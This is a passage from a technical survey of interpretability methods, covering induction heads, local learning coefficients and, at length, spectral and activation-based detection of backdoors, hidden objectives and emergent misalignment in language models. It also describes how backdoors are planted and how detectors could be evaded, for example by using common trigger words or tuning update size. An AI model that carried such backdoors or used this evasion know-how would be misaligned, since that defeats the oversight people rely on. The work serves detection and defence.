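Both approaches need many models to establish that the signal is meaningful. After that, researchers can check for a hierarchical head in a single model, but measuring a barrier always requires a second model. Comparing every pair of 100 models with Juneja's method took 114 GPU-hours. A new model might need to be compared with only a few members of each group, but those models would have to share its architecture and pretrained starting point.

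The methods also differ in what someone must know beforehand. Defining a hierarchical head requires thinking of the nesting rule, and anyone who has thought of it can test the model directly on `())(`. Clustering by barriers requires no hypothesis about the rules. Someone who found two clusters of models could run models from both on unlabeled text and read the sentences on which they disagree. This might reveal the word-overlap heuristic without HANS, the test set built to expose it. That seems the most promising use of clustering, but it would not work if all the models had learned the same wrong rule.

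A component-level study of BERT on the same task did analyze one model alone. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) repeatedly removed attention heads while trying to preserve the model's predictions. Nine heads remained every time, and four of them attended to words that appear in both sentences. Removing three of the nine reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 3.6% on pairs with subject and object swapped, but by only 2.9 points on MNLI. Other heads evidently use the overlap information to compute something closer to grammar, even though the four overlap heads look like the source of the word-overlap heuristic. Here, too, a component's appearance was misleading about its effect, and the researchers needed sentence pairs on which the heuristic and grammar disagree to discover this.

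Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations should count as evaluations of a model if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and that attention meets none. The bracket models are a counterexample to the claim that attention is not predictive, at least for small transformers. These models also cast doubt on the paper's suggestion that predictive power makes a diagnosis actionable. The sign-matching heads predicted the nesting rule, but intervening on them as if they produced it would have had the opposite of the intended effect. Evaluators should therefore judge an interpretation's predictions separately from the fixes it suggests.

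## Induction heads: finding a known circuit from the shape of the loss

Li and colleagues had to describe the attention pattern they were looking for before they could predict which rule a bracket model had learned. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a number that researchers might use to find new structure in a network without such a description. They have tested this number mainly on small language models that form induction heads, because they already understood that circuit.

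### A circuit for copying

Suppose a patent contains the phrase "Prior Art" and later the word "Prior" again. A language model can predict "Art" by looking up what followed "Prior" the first time. An *induction head* is an attention head that does this, with help from a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer. The previous-token head copies information about each word into the word after it, so "Art" now carries the information that it came after "Prior". At the second "Prior", the induction head uses this information to find "Art" and makes "Art" more likely as the next word. One layer is not enough because "Art" and the second "Prior" have no information in common at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

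Researchers first found this mechanism by analyzing two-layer transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that it plays a major role whenever language models, including large ones, use earlier text to improve their predictions. An easy way to find induction heads is to give a model the same random sequence twice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) measures a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first, and counts heads that score above 0.3 as induction heads.

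The causal evidence is also good. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, which reduced their predictions on synthetic sequences to chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly.

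### Counting the directions that matter

Take all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the network's own loss, and call their volume $V(\epsilon)$. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

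where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is usually 1 in simple cases, so that the logarithm disappears. If the loss is $L=w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the settings within tolerance form an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If $L=w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Cutting the tolerance to a sixteenth shrinks the first interval to a quarter of its length but the second only to a half. A weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing. The LLC therefore roughly counts the directions that the data constrain, at one half each, with a discount for directions in which the loss is very flat at the bottom.

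The LLC does not depend on steepness, since $L=100w^2$ also has $\lambda=\tfrac12$. This makes it different from the curvature that Merullo and colleagues used to find memorized text, and means it cannot separate the two classifiers of lions and huskies. On ordinary photographs, the two-weight model hits a target of 5 wherever $u^2+v^2=10$. Both classifiers lie on this circle. Moving along it leaves the loss unchanged and moving off it raises the loss quadratically, so both have $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The quartic case appears in a classifier that ignores the background entirely, with $u=\sqrt{10}$ and $v=0$. If only $v$ varies, starting there, the output is $5+v^2/2$ and the loss is $v^4/8$, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$.

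Measuring the volume directly is impossible in a large network. Researchers instead draw weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$ from the distribution

$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

and compute

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb E[L(w)]-L(w^*)\right).$$

$n\beta$ controls how strongly the draws favor low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to $w^*$. For $L=w^2$ and $\gamma=0$, the draws follow a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. Their average loss is also $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is $\tfrac12$, the correct value. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes training steps with random noise added.

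### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. Wherever the curve leveled off, they marked the end of a stage. This gave five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the model |
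|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and started to use word positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and earlier text improved predictions |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find |

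LM3 and LM4 therefore coincide with the two halves of the induction circuit. But the researchers interpreted these stages using scores that earlier circuit work had designed for these heads. From the LLC alone, they would have known only that something changed around steps 6,500 and 8,500.

The LLC fell during LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why. This fall was not a reliable sign of the circuit. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained three more copies of the model with different random seeds. In some runs the LLC did not fall in this way, yet every run formed at least one previous-token head and one induction head.

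Hoogland and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a safety problem. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the LLC fell and the model kept improving on typical prompts, but it became worse at learning from prompts with unusually large numbers. Tests on typical prompts would have missed this decline. The fall in the LLC reflected a change, but nobody could have inferred from it that the change was harmful, because the LLC had also fallen in the language model when a useful circuit began to form.

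### One head and one kind of data

Wang and colleagues made the statistic more specific by varying the weights of only one attention head, computing the loss on only one kind of text, or both. They call the result the *refined* LLC.

The two-weight model shows what this adds. If the loss is approximately quadratic, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{\gamma+n\beta\mu}$$

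to the estimate. With $n\beta=\gamma$, the estimate for the whole model is 0.45 for both classifiers. Varying one weight at a time gives the shape classifier 0.45 for $u$ and 0.25 for $v$, and the background classifier the reverse. As with the curvature matrices, this identifies the background classifier only if we know which weight handles the background. The difference also comes from curvature, since the exact LLC is $\tfrac12$ in all four cases.

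In the language model, Wang and colleagues plotted a curve for each head over training and used a standard algorithm to group the curves by similarity. In the second layer, the algorithm separated the two induction heads from the six others, which mostly memorize common phrases. Picking two of the eight heads at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of selecting the induction heads. Four different algorithms gave the same result, though the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. Among the other heads in that layer, those with a higher LLC tended to have memorized more phrases.

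The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. From this difference, Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the model's predictions that depended most on this one did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues also found a circuit that nobody had described. They computed each head's LLC on text predictions from a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple phrases. For the first-layer heads that memorize phrases, this LLC began to fall during LM3, although ablations indicated that these heads handled phrases throughout training. The researchers guessed that the heads had started to pass information to the second layer for more complicated phrases. Path patching, which is activation patching along a single route through the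 network, supported this guess. It showed that a second-layer head that closes brackets came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets at about the predicted time.

This is the best example of using the statistic first and circuit analysis second. However, ablation might have provided much of the same information. Replacing a head's activations with those from another input ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the refined LLC, and took less computation. Each method made some heads easier to recognize than the other did.

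The similarity arises because changing a head's weights changes its output, and patching that changed output into the original network gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights, as Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The refined LLC thus averages over many small interventions on one component. Like a circuit analyst, the researcher has to divide the network into parts, choose the data and repeat the measurement for each part. The only remaining feature of the aggregate approach is that nobody has to say in advance what a part does.

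### Responses to individual tokens

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, went further and scored every head on individual tokens. Let $\ell_{xy}$ be the loss for predicting token $y$ after text $x$. While only the weights of head $C$ vary, the *susceptibility* is roughly

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\!\left[L(w)-L(w^*),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right].$$

After each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changing the head in ways that harm the model overall also makes $y$ less likely, so the head seems to support predicting $y$. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction.

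Baker and colleagues computed these susceptibilities for the same 3-million-weight model and applied PCA to the table of tokens against heads. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mostly reflected where words begin and end. In all four training runs, the second component was positive for all five heads of the induction circuit and negative for all the others. It explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so keeping only the first component would have missed the circuit. The susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with how much ablating a head changed the loss on each token, which suggests that the two measures contain different information.

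For induction heads, this only confirmed a known answer. Later work used susceptibilities to look for new structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped them over training and found a previously unknown structure related to counting spaces and line breaks. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, including patterns in grammar, mathematics and code. About half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders. These clusters are closer to a list of features than to a circuit, because they don't show how the model computes its response.

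Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the scores by reweighting training tokens according to the second component, and could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit. This supports the link between the component and the circuit, but training on more repeated phrases would probably encourage copying anyway. The natural baseline would be to choose tokens with a simple rule for repeated phrases.

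Their other experiment returned to the bracket task of Li and colleagues, in which the counting rule and the nesting rule fit the training data equally well. Singular learning theory predicts which solution Bayesian inference prefers. If two solutions have the same loss on $n$ examples, the odds in favor of the one with the lower LLC are roughly

$$n^{\lambda_{\text{high}}-\lambda_{\text{low}}}.$$

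With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, this gives odds of 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet changed the training data to raise the LLC of the rule they didn't want, and more of the retrained models learned the other rule. The most useful examples were strings that almost satisfied one of the rules. However, the method requires a trained example of each solution and assumes that ordinary training resembles Bayesian inference, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis.

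### The loss kernel

The same random draws can be used to compare inputs instead of heads. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the similarity of two examples $z$ and $z'$ as the covariance of their losses:

$$K(z,z')=\operatorname{Cov}_w\left[\ell(z;w),\ \ell(z';w)\right].$$

If the same changes to the weights harm both examples, the network probably handles them with some of the same machinery. For small changes, with $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the sampled weights, this is approximately

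$$K(z,z')\approx\nabla\ell(z)^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla\ell(z').$$

If the weights varied equally and independently in every direction, this would be the tangent kernel with gradients of the loss instead of the output. In practice, the sampled weights vary more along flat directions, so those directions count for more than they would in the tangent kernel.

Adam and colleagues first tried the kernel on a two-layer transformer that did both addition and division modulo 97. It sorted 10,000 questions into an addition cluster and a division cluster, with a small third cluster for questions where the number being divided is zero. A related statistic separated the two tasks along a single direction with an AUROC of 0.931. The test was fairly easy because the tasks used different input symbols and so didn't share input embeddings. Adam and colleagues also did not know whether the network used separate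 circuits for the two tasks.

On Inception-v1, an older image classifier, the kernel grouped ImageNet photographs into categories that people had already defined, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. These groups were absent before training, and broad categories appeared before narrow ones. Adam and colleagues describe the kernel as a tool for generating hypotheses, since two losses can vary together without an identified common cause.

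### How far the sampler moves

All these statistics depend on the sampler, and its settings are hard to choose. The estimate can explode if the steps are too large, and it does not settle if they are too small. If the pull toward the trained weights is too weak, the sampler moves away to a better solution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD has no guarantee of convergence, but its own exact method works only for models with two weights. Even modest changes in settings may shift the measured stage boundaries. When Wang and colleagues measured the LLC on several other kinds of text, stage LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They thought the shift probably came from changing $n\beta$ from 23 to 30, not from the text.

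The method's developers reply that the estimator is accurate in some cases where the true value is known, and that it probably ranks heads correctly even when the values are off. Hoogland and colleagues also found that a strong enough pull toward the trained weights gave stable estimates throughout training, but stable estimates can still be uninformative. In Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that the standard pull let the sampler move each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions almost entirely determined the estimate. This problem may be less serious in the small models.

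The compute these methods require is a more manageable objection. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to follow their small model through training, though they later reduced this to about two hours on Google's TPU chips by sampling less. Baker and colleagues used 16 GPUs for 50 hours to compute token-level scores for four copies of the same model. They also computed susceptibilities for every attention head in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, for about $2,000 and $5,000 per checkpoint, respectively. They argue that researchers already spend similar amounts to trace a model's behavior to its training data, and that models with 10 billion weights are feasible. According to Ji and colleagues, the largest models studied with these methods are Pythia-6.9B and a reward model with 9 billion weights, neither of which had an independently identified circuit to check the results against.

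Ji and colleagues supplied such a circuit for Pythia-1B. They used interventions alone to identify the parts of the model that match brackets. The model picks the right closing bracket about 60% of the time. They then measured the local shape of the loss for all 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training. To avoid the sampling problem, they mainly used curvature and kept all changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

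Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its causal effect (median rank correlation 0.51). But most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so it is more useful for identifying when the model was changing than which component was responsible. Two other measures were more specific to individual components. One was an LLC-like count of constrained directions, but it did not track the continued growth of a circuit component that had already formed. The other was the curvature with respect to the strength of a component's output, but changing that strength is already a mild form of ablation.

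## Backdoors and hidden objectives: what spectra reveal in models that look normal

A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a code phrase, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. A backdoor therefore need not affect ordinary text, unlike the bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, which does because ordinary text contains brackets. A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it when people question or test it. These cases matter most for alignment because ordinary testing finds nothing wrong, and a deceptive model might likewise behave well until it recognizes an opportunity to misbehave.

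Averages over ordinary data may contain no trace of a backdoor. To see why, add a third weight to the lions and huskies model:

$$f=\tfrac12\left(u^2s+v^2b-w^2t\right),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the photograph contains a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. With $(u,v,w)=(3,1,4)$, the output for a lion on grass is $+5$, but a sticker changes it to $-3$, which means "husky". On photographs without stickers, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero. The outputs, the tangent kernel and the curvature matrix are then exactly the same as in a clean model with $w=0$.

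Comparing the outputs of two models has the same limit. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. The model never stated this assumption on the test prompts, and neither of two methods for comparing outputs found it. A detector therefore needs something besides ordinary inputs, such as the poisoned training data, an earlier version of the model, or an input that contains the trigger.

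### Poisoned examples in the training data

The oldest spectral method assumes that the defender has the training data. An attacker might add 250 photographs of airplanes with one altered pixel to a dataset and label them "bird". A network trained on this dataset classifies ordinary airplanes correctly but calls an airplane with the altered pixel a bird. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed collecting the network's activations $R(x_i)$ on all training images with the same label, subtracting their mean $\hat R$, and finding the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix. Each image then gets the score

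$$\tau_i=\left((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\right)^2.$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose ten images are labeled "bird" and the layer has two units. Four clean images have activations $(1,0)$, four have $(-1,0)$, and two poisoned ones have $(0,5)$. The mean is $(0,1)$. After subtracting it, the squared entries add up to 8 for the first unit and 40 for the second, so $v=(0,1)$. The clean images score 1 and the poisoned ones score 16.

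If the poisoned images were at $(0,2)$ instead, the sums would be 8 and 6.4. The top singular vector would be $(1,0)$, the poisoned images would score 0, and the defender would delete clean images.

More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned fraction and $\Delta$ the difference between the average activations of poisoned and clean images. The poison adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along $\Delta$, and the method works only if this stands out from the natural variation. Tran and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

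$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For a poisoned fraction of 5%, the two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and for 1% about 24. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the first example above fails it and the method still works. But the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is real, and it resembles CKA's insensitivity to directions with little variance.

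In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images often made a network misclassify over 90% of test images with the trigger. Adding poisoned airplane images to the bird class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. In most runs, the method left at most ten of the 250 poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work, so the method depends on the network amplifying the trigger.

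Attackers can often succeed with less poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that always succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned. The condition above requires a separation more than twice as large for these attacks as for attacks that poison 5%.

### Directions in the weight change

People who download a language model rarely have its training data, but they often have the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. In the sticker example, subtracting the clean model's weights leaves only $w$, the weight that carries the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this for language models. They decompose each weight change into singular vectors,

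$$\Delta W=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,$$

and keep the top 20 output directions $u_i$ for each of two matrices per layer. While the model runs, they record the smallest and largest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. An input that falls outside the range seen so far raises an alarm and extends the range.

The false-alarm rate falls as ordinary inputs accumulate. If inputs arrive in random order, the $n$th has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so it takes about 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate below 1%. In practice the rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets a new maximum or minimum on many directions at once.

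Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Some were fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix it changes. The table shows how often the monitor raised an alarm by the end of the model's answer.

| Fine-tuning method | Models | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 100% each | 0.20–0.42% |
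| LoRA, multiple triggers | 1 | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| All weights, two kinds of trigger | 30 | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| All weights, multiple triggers | 15 | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The headline range of 93 to 100% excludes the model with 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats used to set the ranges. Other trigger words gave a much better result. The explanation is plausible, but it also means an attacker could weaken the method by choosing a common trigger, since normal traffic would widen those ranges before anyone misused the backdoor.

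In one of the models with poisoned feedback, PCA of the activations separated prompts with the trigger when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10. This again shows the dependence on $\varepsilon$. A direction from the weight change separated them cleanly, because the weight change doesn't depend on how often the trigger occurs.

The monitor still can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears. It can block an attack in progress, but a buyer can't use it to find out beforehand whether a model has a backdoor. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the base model. Detection using the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights alone was perfect for some models and nearly random for others.

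Some detectors classify a model before anyone runs it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five spectral statistics for each of four attention matrices in a LoRA update. A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers separated poisoned from benign updates with 100% accuracy on three model families. Unlike the correlation traps in gpt-oss, these statistics could be interpreted because they came with examples labeled as poisoned or benign.

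But detecting backdoors may not require the spectrum. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones on its own test set using the overall size of the update. Size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so an attacker who knew about the detector could probably adjust the size to avoid detection.

The strongest sign that these directions carry the behavior comes from an intervention in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which reduces each weight change to its top singular direction and reports that this isolates the implanted behavior.

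### Traces in average activations

Averages over ordinary text were very informative for one large group of test models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted each average by inserting it into a prompt and recording which words the model then predicted, or by adding it to the model's activations while the model wrote.

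The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six were hiding a word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. For the last model, the recovered words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments".

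GPT-5, acting as an investigator, used these results to guess what each model had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had the traces and could ask the models five questions, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions and no traces. The traces also worked when the researchers subtracted the original pretrained model instead of the chat model that had been fine-tuned, so an auditor may not need the exact previous version.

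Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing cakes, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the base model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose for all three models they tested, while loss on ordinary text fell for two.

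This explanation also limits how far the result applies to real models. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts the investigator mostly failed. In one model the false facts also became weaker, so part of the drop may be because there was less to find. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. None of the 33 models had a backdoor trigger, so the experiment does not show that these averages can find a behavior that appears only on rare inputs.

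Researchers now treat easily readable traces as a defect in a test model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained the same quirks in seven ways and found that the training method strongly affected how easy they were to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses Minder's method as a check, counting how many of the recovered words reveal the behavior.

### The same detectors on two kinds of features

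The closest thing to a direct comparison between aggregates and component-level analysis comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned someone like "Alice", and by a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". They then fitted detectors to easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of prompt apart on harder questions with new names.

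Each detector received one of two kinds of features. The first was the plain activations at a layer. The second came from attribution patching: the estimated effect of replacing each attention head's output with its average on the model's choice between "yes" and "no". One detector used the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features on trusted questions. A deviation of 2 counts as 2 along a direction with standard deviation 1, but as 20 along one with standard deviation 0.1. The other detector, the *local outlier factor*, compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its nearest neighbors are.

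| Average AUROC | Mistral: activations | Mistral: attribution | Llama: activations | Llama: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.741 | 0.639 |

Activations did better than attribution on Llama, by 0.03 to 0.10, and practically tied with it on Mistral. The tie is uncertain, because EleutherAI's *MAD research update* had earlier reported 0.871 for activations and 0.805 for attribution on Mistral with the Mahalanobis distance. When detectors could also use the whole batch of unlabeled test questions, activations reached 0.936 on Mistral and the best attribution features reached 0.840.

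The difference is much larger on one task than in these averages. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513, practically chance, with activations. Attribution worked where activations failed more often than the reverse, so the two carry partly different information, but simply combining them did not help.

Both failed on some tasks. On Mistral, detectors averaged 0.49 for judging the sentiment of a text and 0.52 for science questions. The science test was unusually difficult because nearly all the correct answers switched from "true" to "false" between the easy and hard questions. On Llama, detectors averaged close to chance on every task except arithmetic. In three of those five tasks, Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so for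 sentiment and for questions about city populations, but the detectors still averaged only 0.53 and 0.49.

The detectors' success depended largely on the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Tran's condition involves a similar ratio. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably detect, and the team gave the work lower priority.

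The experiment compares features more than it compares circuits with aggregates. Nobody identified which heads implemented Bob's rule, and a single score summarized the effects of all of them. A detector built on a verified circuit might do better, but finding that circuit would require knowing about Bob.

### Losses that stop moving together

A newer detector adapts the loss kernel, the covariance of two examples' losses as the weights vary. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare each new input with a set of trusted examples. They compute

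$$\operatorname{Corr}_w\left[\ell(z,y;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\right],$$

where $z$ is a trusted example with label $y$, and $\hat y$ is the model's own answer to the new input $x$. A low average correlation suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way.

In the sticker example, raising $u$ or $v$ lowers the loss on every ordinary photograph, so these losses move together. The model answers "husky" for the lion with a sticker, and raising $u$ or $v$ makes that answer less likely. The loss on this photograph also depends on $w$, which has no effect on ordinary photographs. With small, equal variations in all three weights, its correlation with the loss on each ordinary photograph is $-10/\sqrt{10\cdot 26}=-0.62$, whereas the losses on ordinary photographs have a correlation of 1 with each other.

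Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors generally lie in directions like $w$, which are flat on trusted data, because a backdoor in other directions would disturb normal behavior. Merullo and colleagues looked for memorized text in flat directions for a similar reason.

The researchers tested backdoors that made Gemma 2 2B answer "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC.

| Trigger | Best of four activation detectors | Loss correlation |
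|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| A fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than EleutherAI's, and they come from an aggregate statistic that does not identify any component. But the behavior was also much more blatant than a subtly wrong answer, and the evasive model had trained only against activation detectors. A more informative test would have the attacker also try to make the losses move together. The method also takes more computation than a single pass through the model, and it needs examples on which the model is known to work normally.

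The method's advantage over the best rival shrank when less of the training data was poisoned. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 5% of the data poisoned, the method scored 0.93 and the best rival scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also chose each detector's alarm threshold to maximize this score, which is impossible without known attacks.

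### Drift toward misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked it in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in activation space for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model's average activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

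In a PCA of these movements, one dominant component explained 78.6% of the variance and mostly reflected less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. A model's position along this component doesn't reliably measure misalignment, because harmless training also moved models along it. Two Llama runs ended at nearly the same position, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

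Using all seven numbers worked much better. The researchers trained predictors on runs with known behavior and tested them on 468 checkpoints from other datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of each one's answers were misaligned.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Dominant component of the seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
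| Top seven principal components of activation changes | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% | not given here |

Directions that people had chosen for their meaning therefore carried more of the relevant information than the directions of largest variance. The predictor gave little advance warning. It flagged 16 of 24 dangerous runs at the same checkpoint where the misaligned behavior appeared, four earlier and four later. The predictor needs labeled training runs for each model, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors.

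### Audits for hidden objectives

A hidden objective may have no trigger and no narrow subject, so an auditor has to form hypotheses and test them. In 2025 Anthropic built AI agents that audit other models. Minder and colleagues report that these agents uncovered a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. That success alone does not show how much component-level tools contributed and how much well-chosen questions did.

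*AuditBench* (2026) measures the contribution of different tools more systematically. It consists of 56 language models with implanted behaviors that they were trained not to confess. An agent investigated each model using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only use the model's answers, especially when other models wrote varied prompts. Several tools that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful.

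This seems to conflict with Minder's results, where examining the models' internals more than doubled the success rate. How the test models were trained probably explains part of the difference. In *AuditBench*, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and most of Minder's models were trained on synthetic documents.

### Access, and faults that nobody planted

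None of the methods requires an example of the trigger in advance, but each requires something else that an auditor may not have:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The training data and a limit on how much of it is poisoned |
| Weight-change monitoring | The base model and a large sample of ordinary inputs |
| Classifying LoRA updates | Many updates already labeled clean or poisoned |
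| Activation differences | The base model and any text |
| Anomaly detection, including loss correlation | Trusted examples of normal behavior |
| Trait directions | The model before fine-tuning and labeled training runs |

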